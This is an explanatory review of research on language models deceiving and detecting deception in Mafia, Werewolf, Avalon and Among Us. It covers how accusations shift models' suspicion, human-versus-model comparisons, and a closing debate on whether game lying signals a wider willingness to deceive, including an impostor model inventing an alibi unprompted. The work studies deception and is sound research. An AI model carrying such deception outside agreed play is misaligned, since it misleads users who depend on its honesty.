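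A vote comes after everybody has spoken, so it can't show which message changed a listener's mind. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) privately questioned every living agent after each public message in games of Mafia. Their program asks the questions on a copy of the conversation, so neither the questions nor the answers enter the game.

In one game, six players were alive on the first day. Three ranked Alex as the most suspicious, two ranked Gray first and one ranked Casey first. Then Logan, a mafioso, criticised how Gray, an innocent player, had interpreted the night. Four players then ranked Gray first, but the other two switched to Logan. After Logan's partner Finley spoke next and also criticised Gray, five players ranked Gray first, and all five later voted Gray out.

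Logan's accusation seems to have drawn suspicion to both Logan and Gray, and the suspicion settled on Gray only after Finley spoke. Two of the six rankings came from Logan and Finley, who knew the truth and may have answered strategically. Bailey, one of the other players, switched from Logan to Gray and voted for Gray, but still called Gray a villager when asked separately, with confidence falling only from 80 to 75, so a listener can apparently go along with an accusation without quite believing it.

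These private rankings predict votes. In 30 games that DeepSeek agents played in Russian, honest players voted for their top suspect 86% of the time, compared with 24% expected by chance. But the answers are unstable. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same questions five times at each of nine saved points, pairs of answers disagreed 47% of the time, mostly during introductions and at night. One listener's change of mind after one message may therefore be noise, so measuring the effect of accusations requires many accusations.

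### How 1,224 accusations moved suspicion

Yu-Yu Yang and colleagues collected that many for *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, from September 2026. Their method has five steps:

1. Language models play 200 seven-player games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. The prompts give no strategic advice.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 marks every daytime message in which one player suspects another (says that the player may be a wolf) or accuses another (says so outright). Two of the researchers relabelled 150 messages and agreed with Claude on 144.
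3. For each message, the program reconstructs what one or two surviving honest players had seen, and shows this to the model being tested.
4. The model rates the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf).
5. The program adds the message, reminds the model of its ratings, and asks how far the message shifts each of them. Answers again run from −3 to +3, and a positive number means more suspicion.

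The main test covered 29 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Some ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 40 configurations in total. A smaller test in the appendix added six closed models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The next table gives the average shifts after direct accusations:

| Listener | Villager accuses: target | Villager accuses: accuser | Wolf accuses: target | Wolf accuses: accuser |
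|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | +0.94 | −0.54 | +0.70 | −0.47 |
| 5–9 billion | +1.03 | −0.75 | +0.88 | −0.73 |
| 10–29 billion | +1.04 | −0.36 | +0.78 | −0.14 |
| 30 billion or more | +0.96 | −0.44 | +0.66 | −0.08 |
| All 40 open configurations | +0.98 | −0.51 | +0.74 | −0.34 |
| Six closed models | +0.52 | −0.26 | −0.13 | +0.50 |

When the listeners were open models, a wolf's accusation raised suspicion of the target by 0.74 and lowered suspicion of the wolf by 0.34. A hint raised suspicion of the target by much less (0.30) but lowered suspicion of the wolf slightly more (0.40). When the listeners were closed models, wolves' accusations backfired on average.

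To see what such numbers mean, suppose that Boris is a wolf and says, "Elena is a werewolf." David, an ordinary villager, has rated Boris −2 and Elena −1, so he thinks both are probably innocent but is surer of Boris. After the accusation he reports a shift of +1 for Elena and −1 for Boris. Adding these to his earlier ratings puts Elena at 0 and Boris at −3. The gap between them has grown from one point to three, and half of that growth comes from Boris looking better. (The study did not ask for new ratings, so the addition is only an illustration.)

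David trusted Boris, and trust made a large difference. Yang and colleagues call an accuser trusted if the listener rated them −3 or −2, and distrusted if the listener rated them +2 or +3. The next table combines wolves' hints and direct accusations. Each cell gives the shift for the target, then the shift for the wolf.

| Listener | Trusted wolf | Neutral | Distrusted wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 open configurations | +0.96 / −0.52 | +0.53 / −0.40 | +0.14 / −0.14 |
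| Open, 30 billion or more | +1.00 / −0.43 | +0.60 / −0.25 | −0.12 / +0.47 |
| Six closed models | +0.81 / −0.55 | +0.05 / +0.43 | −0.62 / +0.87 |

For the open models, an accusation from a trusted wolf moved suspicion of the target by 0.96, and one from a trusted villager moved it by 0.94. Whether the accusation was correct also made little difference. Suspicion of the target moved by 0.97 when trusted wolves accused an innocent player and by 0.89 when they accused their own partner.

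### What a careful listener would do

Yang and colleagues interpret these results as a failure to combine what someone says with how trustworthy they are. To judge that interpretation, we need to know how a careful listener would react.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a model from psychology in which the listener works out what the speaker stands to gain. The speaker chooses words to increase a mixture of two rewards:

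joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). In Werewolf, even a selfish villager wants David to vote correctly because they win together, while a wolf gains from David's mistakes. So David has to estimate how likely Boris would be to make this accusation if he were a villager and if he were a wolf.

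The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Suppose these are the chances that Boris accuses Elena:

| If Boris is | and Elena is | he accuses her |
|---|---|---|
| a villager | a wolf | 30% of the time |
| a villager | innocent | 15% of the time |
| a wolf | innocent | 25% of the time |
| a wolf | his partner | 5% of the time |

Here "villager" includes anyone on the honest side. David knows that two of the other six players are wolves, which leaves 15 possible pairs. Elena and Boris are both wolves in one of them, only Elena is a wolf in four, only Boris in four, and neither in six. If David has no other evidence, he weights each pair by the chance of the accusation:

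- Elena is a wolf: 4 × 30 + 1 × 5 = 125
- Elena is innocent: 4 × 25 + 6 × 15 = 190

The chance that Elena is a wolf rises from 33% to 125/315, or 40%. The chance that Boris is a wolf is (1 × 5 + 4 × 25)/315, which is still 33%.

If David already has an opinion of Boris, the same accusation should affect him differently:

| Chance that Boris is a wolf | Elena before | Elena after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 52% |
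| 33% | 33% | 40% |
| 90% | 22% | 10% |

David should suspect Elena much more if someone he trusts accuses her, but less if the accuser is probably a wolf, because wolves mostly accuse innocent players.

David can't see the role cards, so he should react the same way to a trusted wolf and a trusted villager unless their words differ. The similarity between 0.96 and 0.94 doesn't by itself show gullibility. The harmful mistake came earlier, when the listener decided to trust the wolf. The smaller models made a clearer error with accusers they distrusted. Among models of up to 4 billion parameters, suspicion of the target still rose by 0.30 after a distrusted wolf spoke, and suspicion of that wolf fell by 0.56.

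The closed models came closest to the careful listener, since their suspicion of the target fell by 0.62 when they distrusted the wolf. They were also better at recognising wolves beforehand, rating real wolves an average of 2.01 points higher than real villagers, compared with 1.31 for the largest open models. If each message counts equally, the averages imply that the closed models trusted the wolf in at most about a quarter of the messages wolves sent. But a wolf they trusted still raised their suspicion of the target by 0.81.

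Experiments outside games suggest why reasoning about a speaker's motives may fail in a long conversation. Wu and colleagues gave language models short scenarios that stated how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would earn from a recommendation. For models without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between their answers and the careful listener's was above 0.78. With 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, it fell below 0.2, partly because other information distracted the models from the speaker's motives. A prompt that drew attention to motives improved the results. A Werewolf transcript also contains many distractions, so a similar prompt might help there, but Yang and colleagues leave that to future work.

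### Why accusing lowers suspicion of the accuser

In the calculation, David's opinion of Boris did not change because, with the invented numbers, Boris is equally likely to accuse Elena whether he is a wolf or a villager. If villagers were one and a half times as likely as wolves to accuse someone, an accusation would lower Boris's chance of being a wolf from 33% to 25%, and listeners would be right to trust accusers a little more. Villagers may accuse more often than mafiosi in games where the mafiosi are timid. This is less likely with language models such as the agents that He and colleagues trained, which often accused innocent players. Yang and colleagues' tables don't show how often each side accused someone.

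A player who believes an accusation also has reason to trust the accuser. If Elena is revealed to be a wolf, the chance that Boris, who accused her, is also a wolf falls to 5/125, or 4%, because wolves rarely accuse their partners. If she is revealed to be innocent, that chance rises to 100/190, or 53%. A listener who believes the accusation too readily before her card is revealed will therefore also trust Boris too much.

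For the same reason, a wolf who sacrifices a teammate benefits late, if at all. When a trusted wolf accused a partner, suspicion of the wolf immediately fell by 0.45, no more than the 0.52 drop after accusing an innocent player. When a distrusted wolf accused a partner, suspicion of the wolf rose by 0.29.

People also tend to think better of accusers. Kennedy and Schweitzer (2018), in *Building trust by tearing others down*, had an actor exaggerate a group's test scores so that everyone in the group earned more. In half the sessions, a second actor told him, "That's pretty unethical." Participants could then entrust up to $3 to the two actors. They gave the second actor $1.51 on average if he had made the accusation and $1.19 if he had kept quiet. They also rated the cheater as less trustworthy after the accusation, although participants in both conditions had watched him cheat.

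Kennedy and Schweitzer explain this as a signal of integrity, since accusing someone is risky and suggests that the accuser cares about the rule. In Mafia, however, listeners usually can't check whether an accusation is true. Another of their experiments, conducted online, came closer to this. Participants read that one presenter had called another's proposals unethical, before they saw the proposals themselves. They rated their trust in him on a seven-point scale, and rated it again once they had seen the proposals:

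| What the presenter said | Truth unknown | Proposals were unethical | Proposals were ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | 4.54 | 5.28 | 3.94 |
| Neutral remark about the proposals | 4.92 | 4.62 | 4.77 |
| No comment | 4.14 | 4.13 | 4.15 |

The accuser was trusted more than somebody who said nothing, but less than somebody who made a neutral remark. Some of the benefit of accusing may therefore come from taking part. When the accusation proved false, the accuser lost this gain but was trusted no less than somebody who had kept quiet (the difference between 3.94 and 4.15 could be chance). If listeners in Mafia react like this, an innocent card harms a false accuser less than the calculation implies.

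Listeners in Mafia have more reason to suspect an accuser's motives than people judging a business presentation do. Kennedy and Schweitzer found that accusers gained no trust if they had just proposed something unethical. However, UC Santa Cruz's *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001) summarises four experiments by the psychologists Derek Rucker and Anthony Pratkanis in which people blamed the target and exonerated the accuser, even when the researchers had raised suspicions about the accuser's motives or given evidence of the accuser's guilt. The summary gives no effect sizes, and the two sets of results may not conflict, because blame for a misdeed is different from general trust.

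### How far to trust the measurements

The way Yang and colleagues ask about beliefs may affect the answers. Reminding the model of its earlier rating could anchor it, and asking how far a message shifts that rating may prompt it to report a shift. Even so, "no shift" was the most common answer, at 42% among the largest open models. The researchers chose this design because a model asked for a fresh rating might reconsider the whole game instead of the one message. The instability that Karpov and colleagues found suggests this concern was reasonable. But Yang and colleagues did not compare accusations with messages that accuse nobody, so part of the shift could come from the question itself.

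Six of the seven models appear in both the list of models that played the games and the list of models tested, although the paper describes the two groups as distinct. Some models therefore judged speeches written by copies of themselves, which may have been unusually familiar to them.

A single scale from village to wolf also leaves out some of what a listener learns. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) points out that a player's claim to be the seer can make it more likely both that they are the real seer and that they are a bluffing werewolf. These changes could cancel out on the scale and look like no shift.

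Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested longer stretches of play in *AVCORP*. After each round of Avalon, an honest player rated how suspicious everyone else was, on five levels from minimal to extreme. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on written examples of this reasoning. In 25 new games, their best version identified the deceivers better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. The trained model had an advantage because those games came from the same program as its training examples, but it also did better than its untrained version in 20 games between people.

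The examples cover what a player wants others to believe only when that player is already under strong suspicion. They therefore don't teach the model to question the motives of a trusted player, though Yang and colleagues found accusations most effective when they came from trusted players. The ratings reflect missions and votes as well as talk, so they can't isolate the effect of one accusation.

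Over a whole game, a successful accusation may only delay the wolf's exposure. In *WOLF*, average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%. Suspicion of impostors also rose during meetings in Mirakhor's AmongUs-X games. A delay can still be enough for the wolf to win, since each wrong vote removes an innocent player.

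None of these studies measured people's beliefs immediately before and after a single accusation in a social deduction game. Two come close. In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, players recorded their beliefs about one another's roles during 20 games. In *Nonverbal Behaviors “Speak” Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure*, 379 players of a game based on Mafia and The Resistance rated one another's trustworthiness at several points. But many people may speak between two ratings, so it is hard to tell whose words caused a change.

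## Are language models harder to catch than people?

In January 2026, Kao, Vats and Davis concluded that language models deceive better than people in Mafia. They gave one detector transcripts of games between models and games between people, and it identified the mafiosi less often in the models' games. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the human games were probably easier to solve for reasons unrelated to lying. Games that mix people and models test the question more directly, but researchers have run too few of them to settle it.

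### One detector for two sets of games

Kao and colleagues ran 35 games, each with ten copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two of the ten were mafiosi. Kao's team compared these games with 28 of the 44 human games that Ibraheem and colleagues had collected, leaving out those in which people did not vote or had technical problems. The GPT-4o games kept most of the rules of the human games, including days of two and a half minutes, and the agents could speak whenever they chose.

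Kao and colleagues cut off each game's transcript at the end of each day, which gave 111 transcripts from GPT-4o and 87 from people. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, read each transcript and named two suspects. It could see who the town had voted out, but not their roles. The researchers took a lower success rate for this detector to mean that the mafia had deceived better.

| Transcript ends on | GPT-4o: at least one mafioso named | People: at least one named | GPT-4o: both named | People: both named |
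|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 0 of 35 | 3 of 28 |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 3 of 35 | 3 of 28 |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 4 of 32 | 4 of 23 |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
| All days | 52.27% | 58.62% | 8.09% | 12.64% |

Some of these successes are luck. Two names picked at random from the ten players include at least one mafioso 37.8% of the time, since 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain none. The detector did better than this overall, but slightly worse on the first day of GPT-4o's games.

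### Why the difference could be chance

The detector named at least one mafioso 6.4 percentage points less often in GPT-4o's games. If every transcript were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.523 × 0.477 / 111 + 0.586 × 0.414 / 87) = 0.071

or 7.1 points. The gap is therefore less than one standard error. If GPT-4o and people were equally easy to catch, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would appear more than a third of the time. For naming both mafiosi, the gap is 4.5 points and the standard error 4.4.

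The transcripts are not independent, because a transcript that runs to day 3 contains everything in the same game's transcript that stops at day 2. If the detector gave the same answer for every transcript of a game, the comparison would in effect be between 35 results and 28, and the standard error would be 12.6 points. The correct standard error is between 7.1 and 12.6 points. Reliably detecting a real difference of 6.4 points would take about 950 independent transcripts of each kind.

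On day 4, the detector did better against GPT-4o on both measures, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the result is "consistent regardless of the game days". Only 17 transcripts reached day 4, so this reversal doesn't show that people are harder to catch in long games.

### Why the human games were easier to solve

The human games had 9.5 players on average, so random guessing does slightly better in them. Kao and colleagues put its score at 40.3%, and this higher baseline accounts for 2.5 of the 6.4 points.

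The night kills probably matter more, since a detector can rule out the victims as mafiosi. The human games began with a night and GPT-4o's began with a day, so at the end of any day the human transcript includes one more victim. On day 1, a random guess among the remaining players finds a mafioso 38% of the time in a GPT-4o game and about 44% in a human game. Averaged over all the transcripts, the figures are about 43% and 51%.

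So a guesser who understood the rules but ignored the conversation would score about eight points higher on the human games than on GPT-4o's, which is more than the gap between the detector's scores on the two sets. The detector beat such guessing by slightly more in GPT-4o's games (about ten points, compared with eight), but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

The transcripts also differ in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six. Multiplying by the number of messages gives almost 30,000 words per game for GPT-4o and 430 for people. Kao and colleagues considered whether long transcripts might overwhelm the detector, but rejected the idea because the detector's accuracy rose as they gave it more days to read. This is not strong evidence against it, since each extra day also brings another vote and usually another death. Giving the detector GPT-4o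 transcripts cut to the length of human ones would test the idea directly.

A detector's success also depends on how the innocent players behave. In GPT-4o's games, the same model wrote every part, so mafiosi and bystanders would sound alike even if the mafiosi had no special skill. The human players were paid online workers, in 28 groups, who differed in how much they wrote and how hard they tried. A mafioso could be hard to pick out because he lies well or because the bystanders look just as guilty, and we can't tell which from the detector's accuracy.

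In one game, the detector identified a bystander, Ronny, as mafia, partly because he had tried to "redirect suspicion towards others". In another, it identified a bystander, Elliot, as mafia, although he had accused and voted against River, one of the mafiosi. Kao and colleagues present both errors as evidence that the mafia blended in, and point out that mafiosi rarely vote against each other. But the second error could equally come from a detector that overestimates how often mafiosi sacrifice a teammate.

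Kao and colleagues also use role labels, so GPT-4-Turbo may have identified mafiosi from votes and deaths rather than from lies. Their result also doesn't show whether people would find GPT-4o's mafiosi equally hard to identify.

### How werewolves and villagers differ when models write both

*Hidden in Plain Text* doesn't identify which features of the conversation helped the detector. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) looked for such features in 5,404 speeches that 12 models made in 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf. No people played, so the study can't compare people with models. But it shows how easily other differences between roles can be mistaken for signs of lying.

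Each game had 12 players. The werewolves' side had three ordinary werewolves and a wolf king, who may shoot another player when he dies. The good side had four ordinary villagers, who have no special powers, and a seer, a witch, a hunter and a guard. Seers report inspections, and wolf kings often imitate players with special powers, so a program that compares everyone on the two sides may mostly learn how each role talks. Cui and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on 1,394 speeches by ordinary werewolves and 1,791 by ordinary villagers.

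They demonstrated the problem with a classifier based on short sequences of characters. It distinguished the werewolves' side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, which sounds like excellent lie detection. But it distinguished villagers from the special roles on their own side with 90% accuracy, although those players all want the same result. (Both figures are probably too high, because speeches from one game could appear in both the training and the test data.)

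Ordinary werewolves expressed both certainty and uncertainty more often than villagers, after adjustment for the model and speech length. Each difference is about one extra match with the researchers' word lists per 1,400 words. These are averages over many speeches, so they don't show that werewolves contradict themselves. A werewolf might, for example, sound sure that an innocent player is guilty and doubtful that his partner is, but the word counts don't show what the speaker was certain about.

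Among the word counts, emotional intensity separated werewolf speeches from villager speeches most clearly. A random werewolf speech scored higher than a random villager speech about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai*, which means "too". When Cui and colleagues removed it from their list of 13 terms, the adjusted difference fell from 0.139 matches per 100 words to 0.002.

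*Tai* often has little to do with emotion. One werewolf used it to call two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", a judgement about evidence. A villager called somebody's vote "too absurd", and another werewolf used the word in a phrase meaning "does not really support". The word count correlated only weakly (0.16) with people's judgements of how emotional the same speeches were.

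### What human readers and other models noticed

Excessive defensive explanation was one of six qualities that the three human raters scored in 392 of these speeches:

| Quality | Werewolves' average minus villagers' | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive defensive explanation | +0.42 | Yes |
| Presenting oneself as reliable or fair | +0.32 | Yes |
| Focus on oneself | +0.26 | Yes |
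| Strong emotion | +0.19 | Yes |
| Appeals to loyalty or trust in place of evidence | +0.08 | No |
| Confident claims with little basis | −0.05 | No |

The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.87 for every quality. Werewolves used slightly more words that express certainty, but the raters did not find their claims more overconfident. Unlike a word count, a rater's score can reflect whether the speaker has grounds for being sure.

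These results also call for some caution, because Cui and colleagues picked most of these qualities after two language models had scored a larger set of speeches. The same four qualities separated the roles in the models' scores and in the human ratings. The human ratings confirm that readers can see the differences, but they are not an independent search for the best clues.

The five language models that told werewolves from villagers with 61–70% accuracy also had help that a player would lack. The prompt named the model that wrote the speech, and the labelled examples, two for each role, came from that model. Without those examples, their accuracy was 53–61%, not far above a coin toss. Even with the examples, the least accurate judge, gpt-oss-120b, recognised only 41% of the werewolf speeches, because it usually answered "villager".

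### Why the researchers do not call this a signature of lying

Werewolves and villagers in a real game differ in what they know, what they want and what has already happened to them. The test in which six models wrote new speeches removes some of these differences, because the public conversation stayed the same and only one sentence of the prompt changed:

- An ordinary villager was told to speak normally.
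- An ordinary werewolf was told to speak as a villager would.
- An ordinary werewolf was told to speak so as to avoid suspicion.

The extra certainty appeared under both werewolf prompts. None of the prompts named the werewolves' partners, so knowledge of the partners can't explain it. The extra intensifiers again disappeared when the researchers removed *tai*.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that each werewolf prompt changed both the speaker's identity and its goal, so either could have caused the effect. A model may express more certainty whenever it is trying to make an impression. An additional prompt telling an innocent villager to avoid suspicion would help separate the effects of identity and goal.

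Cui and colleagues describe their results as "role-associated language rather than verified lying". They used role labels and never checked whether any speech was true. They also had no games between people for comparison, so the patterns might be common to Werewolf players in general rather than specific to language models.

The surviving speakers are also a selected group, since the werewolves still speaking late in a game are the ones the village failed to catch. Players on the werewolves' side who were eliminated early had used fewer expressions of certainty than those who survived the first round, and had referred to other players more. Sounding sure may have helped the survivors, but the difference could also be due to the models the players ran on or the state of the game.

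### Games that mix people and models

Having people and models play against the same human opponents would answer the question more directly. Early results favoured people. In February 2023, Shibata and colleagues placed their agent, Deep Wolf, in five-player Werewolf games with four people. It won 29% of its games as the werewolf, while people averaged 52%. As an ordinary villager, it won about as often as people did.

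In October 2023, Xu and colleagues found that their agent's win rate in games with six people was comparable to a person's. But those people knew which player was the agent, so they could have treated it differently from the start.

*Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) describes games in which 13 people took turns playing alongside eight AI agents. The agents playing werewolves could convince other agents, but people often found them suspicious, and the werewolves won less often when a person was present. This is another reason to be cautious about a detector like GPT-4-Turbo, since a model may miss what a person would notice.

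By January 2025, a model trained specifically for Werewolf was competitive with strong players. For *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 17 experienced players record 331 games and the reasons for their decisions. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model, MaKTO-72b, to imitate these records, then improved it using its own games against a variety of other models. In the games against people, it controlled every player on one side, and its opponents had more than 1,000 games' experience.

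| Werewolves | Villagers' side | Werewolves won |
|---|---|---|
| MaKTO-72b | People | 7 of 10 |
| People | MaKTO-72b | 5 of 10 |

MaKTO-72b may be harder to catch than people, but ten games are far too few to show it. Seven wins in ten games fits any true win rate from about 35% to 93%. The two groups of werewolves also faced different opponents, and part of MaKTO-72b's training rewarded it for using its night kills on players with special powers, which helps a werewolf win without making it better at lying.

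The most recent comparison suggests the opposite. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, ran 20 games in August 2026 with one person and seven models, ranging from the old GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.5. When the person was one of the two werewolves, the werewolves won eight out of ten games, compared with nine out of 20 in the matching games without people. When the person was on the good side, that side won seven out of ten, compared with 18 out of 20 without people.

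Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the two groups of werewolves about one time in eight. The difference may also have a simpler explanation than human skill. In a sample day that He, Huang and colleagues published, both werewolves, played by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, said that another player's view looked "somewhat like agenda-setting", a phrase none of the honest players used. Three villagers, played by three other models, all said they most wanted to hear one player's explanation.

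Different models are unlikely to produce identical wording by accident, so the program or its prompts probably shaped these sentences. If werewolves regularly received their own stock phrases, the models' messages would have contained an obvious clue that was missing from those of a human werewolf who wrote freely. One sample day isn't enough to show how often this happened.

Nearly all these comparisons use small samples. Reliably distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 50% one takes almost 400 games of each kind. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, from March 2026, lists experiments with mixed groups of people and agents as future work.

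### When people are the deceivers

When the roles are reversed, a program can catch human deceivers without being especially good at reading them. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAIL, an Avalon agent that plays only on the good side and won 67% of its games against novice human players.

GRAIL divides the work between two programs. One uses the missions, votes and results to calculate how likely each player is to be evil. It learned to do this from more than 100,000 games recorded without any conversation. The other is a language model, GPT-4.1 in the games between agents, which reads the chat and outputs only whether suspicion of a player should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL gives this output almost no weight early in the game, when there is little evidence.

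A player can therefore talk convincingly and still give himself away by the players he approves for a mission. Against evil teams of language-model agents, four copies of GRAIL won between 45% and 90% of games, depending on the opponent. GRAIL's win rate against people falls within that range, but the comparison is loose because GRAIL also had human teammates in those games.

### Recognising a machine is different from recognising a liar

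In several studies, people were asked to identify the AI player. In Mafia, their answers don't measure deception, because the AI is as likely as anyone else to be innocent. Recognising that Jackie is a language model doesn't help a player work out Jackie's role.

In June 2025, Eckhaus and colleagues published a study of 21 games that people played with a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agent. After the games, people identified the agent correctly 59.6% of the time. A random guess among the other players would have been right only about 15% of the time, although the researchers say people struggled to detect the agent. The agent's messages were more than twice as long as people's, and a classifier told them apart almost perfectly.

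Yet the agent won about as often as people did, both as a bystander and as a mafioso. People could apparently recognise it without finding it any more suspicious. The evidence for its success as a mafioso is slight, though, because with roles assigned at random it would have been in the mafia in only about five of the 21 games.

Training can quickly change a model's style. In 2024, everyone interviewed for *Helmsman of the Masses?* said that the AI players were easy to recognise because they kept urging others to provide more information instead of analysing the game. One agent accused a player of staying silent when that player had not yet had a turn to speak. In Ye and colleagues' games, people judged whether each of the other players was human. They were right about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time but about MaKTO-72b only 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Most of that drop came from training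 the model to imitate experienced players, since people were right 53% of the time about a version with only that training.

Spotting a machine is the same as spotting a deceiver only when every machine in the game is a deceiver. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes such a game, DoppelBot, in which three to five school pupils chat anonymously with an equal number of AI doubles that impersonate them, then vote out the suspected bots.

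### Choosing between an honest model and a deceptive one

If both suspects are machines, sounding like a machine is no longer a clue. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with visitors to an Italian science festival. Each visitor could put up to four questions to each of two copies of GPT-4.1, both accused of the same offence, such as sending an abusive email. One copy had to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. This interrogation game measures how well people catch a lying model, though it has no group or vote between players.

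Visitors chose the right copy in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%, which is slightly but clearly better than chance. Asking more questions didn't help. Visitors who directly accused a copy of lying were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

Deflection was the main sign of the deceptive copy. It asked the visitor three times as many questions as the honest copy did, and it hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%. A simple classifier that used these habits and answer length identified the deceptive copy 75.6% of the time.

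Candussio and colleagues attribute the gap to people failing to use an available clue. But the classifier was trained on hundreds of sessions labeled with the answer, while a visitor saw one conversation with each copy and could not know which habits to look for. Telling half the visitors beforehand that the liar tends to answer questions with questions would show how much of the gap comes from not knowing this habit.

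## What does lying in a game show about a language model's honesty?

The deceptive copy of GPT-4.1 at the science festival lied because its instructions allowed it to, so its lies are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 is a dishonest model. Lies in games like Mafia and Among Us are harder to interpret, because many prompts give the model only the rules and a role, and it works out for itself that a false alibi would help.

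Some people argue that lying in Mafia shows skill at playing a character and nothing about honesty, because all the players have agreed to allow it. Others argue that the skill is the same wherever the model uses it, and that a model that lies to win without being told to lie gives some evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### The role-play argument

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is always playing a character. It produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, so it tends to speak as a helpful assistant would if the text begins by describing one, or as a werewolf would if the text begins by describing a werewolf. On this account the model has no literal beliefs or intentions, so it cannot itself set out to deceive anyone, but it can play a character who does.

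They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot usually picks no object and gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well.

Shanahan and colleagues still distinguish three kinds of false statement by how a model behaves:

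- If it is making something up, its answer varies widely when the user regenerates it.
- If it is playing an honest character but has learned something false, it gives much the same answer every time.
- If it is playing a deceiver, its answer may be stable in one conversation but changes with what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

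A werewolf who invents an inspection that nobody can check behaves like the car dealer. Deception in games can therefore be systematic and well aimed even if the role-play argument is right.

The role-play account is less reassuring than it first sounds. If everything a chatbot says is role play, then its truthful answers to users are too, and what matters is how easily a conversation can move it from one character to another. Shanahan and colleagues add that someone who had sent real money to a swindler would take little comfort in learning that the swindler was a chatbot playing a part. They also wrote mainly about models before the later training that makes them into assistants, and they say it is unclear how far their account still applies after that training, which most of the models in recent game studies have had.

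### The disposition argument

This argument combines a claim about ability with a claim about willingness. The claim about ability is easy to accept because the skills needed to lie well in Mafia aren't specific to the game. A player has to keep track of what each listener knows, choose a story that fits the public facts and stick to it.

The claim about willingness is harder to establish. Bluffing at poker doesn't usually make us distrust people, because we have seen most of them stop when they leave the table. We have to test whether a language model also limits its deception to games.

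Even a prompt that contains only the rules may lead a model to lie, because the model has probably read about the game. Using a less familiar game reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a new two-player game in which one player can send the other a message, but acknowledges that the models may still have recognised the general structure and adopted a deceptive persona.

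*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same problem for fictional scenarios in general. A model may be trying to make somebody believe something false, or it may have read the prompt as a request to write a deceptive character. Games are slightly better than most fiction for telling these apart, because there is a real listener and we can measure whether the lie achieves its purpose of changing a vote. But a model that is playing a character well would also adapt to the other players.

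### What would separate the two

The arguments predict different results when something other than the model's role changes:

| Test | If lying is confined to agreed play | If it reflects a general willingness to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive people who have not agreed to it | The model mostly stops lying | It keeps lying when that pays |
| Compare many models | The best deceivers in games are no less honest with users | They are less honest with users |
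| Train a model only to deceive in games | Its honesty elsewhere stays the same | Its honesty elsewhere gets worse |
| Look inside the model | Lies in games look different from sincere lies | They look alike |

The table omits a high win rate as a werewolf because we would expect one under either argument. The last test is weaker than it looks because it requires examples of a model lying in earnest, and most of the examples researchers have come from prompts that ask the model to pretend.

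### How deception varied across models in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of *Among Us* to see whether models would deceive without being told to. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors. The prompts explained the rules and gave no examples of lies, but they told impostors to choose their words carefully because everyone would be voting.

In one published turn, an impostor in an empty room planned to go to Security, where it had been assigned a task, so that it could later claim to have been working there. Nothing in the prompt had suggested an alibi. Impostors also sometimes told the truth, apparently to gain trust, while crewmates almost never lied.

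Golechha and Garriga-Alonso then ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, all long since superseded. They gave each model one Elo rating as an impostor, called Deception Elo, and another as a crewmate. Every model started at 1500, and its rating changed after each game:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor whose rating equals the crewmates' average has an expected result of 0.5, so it gains 16 points if it wins.

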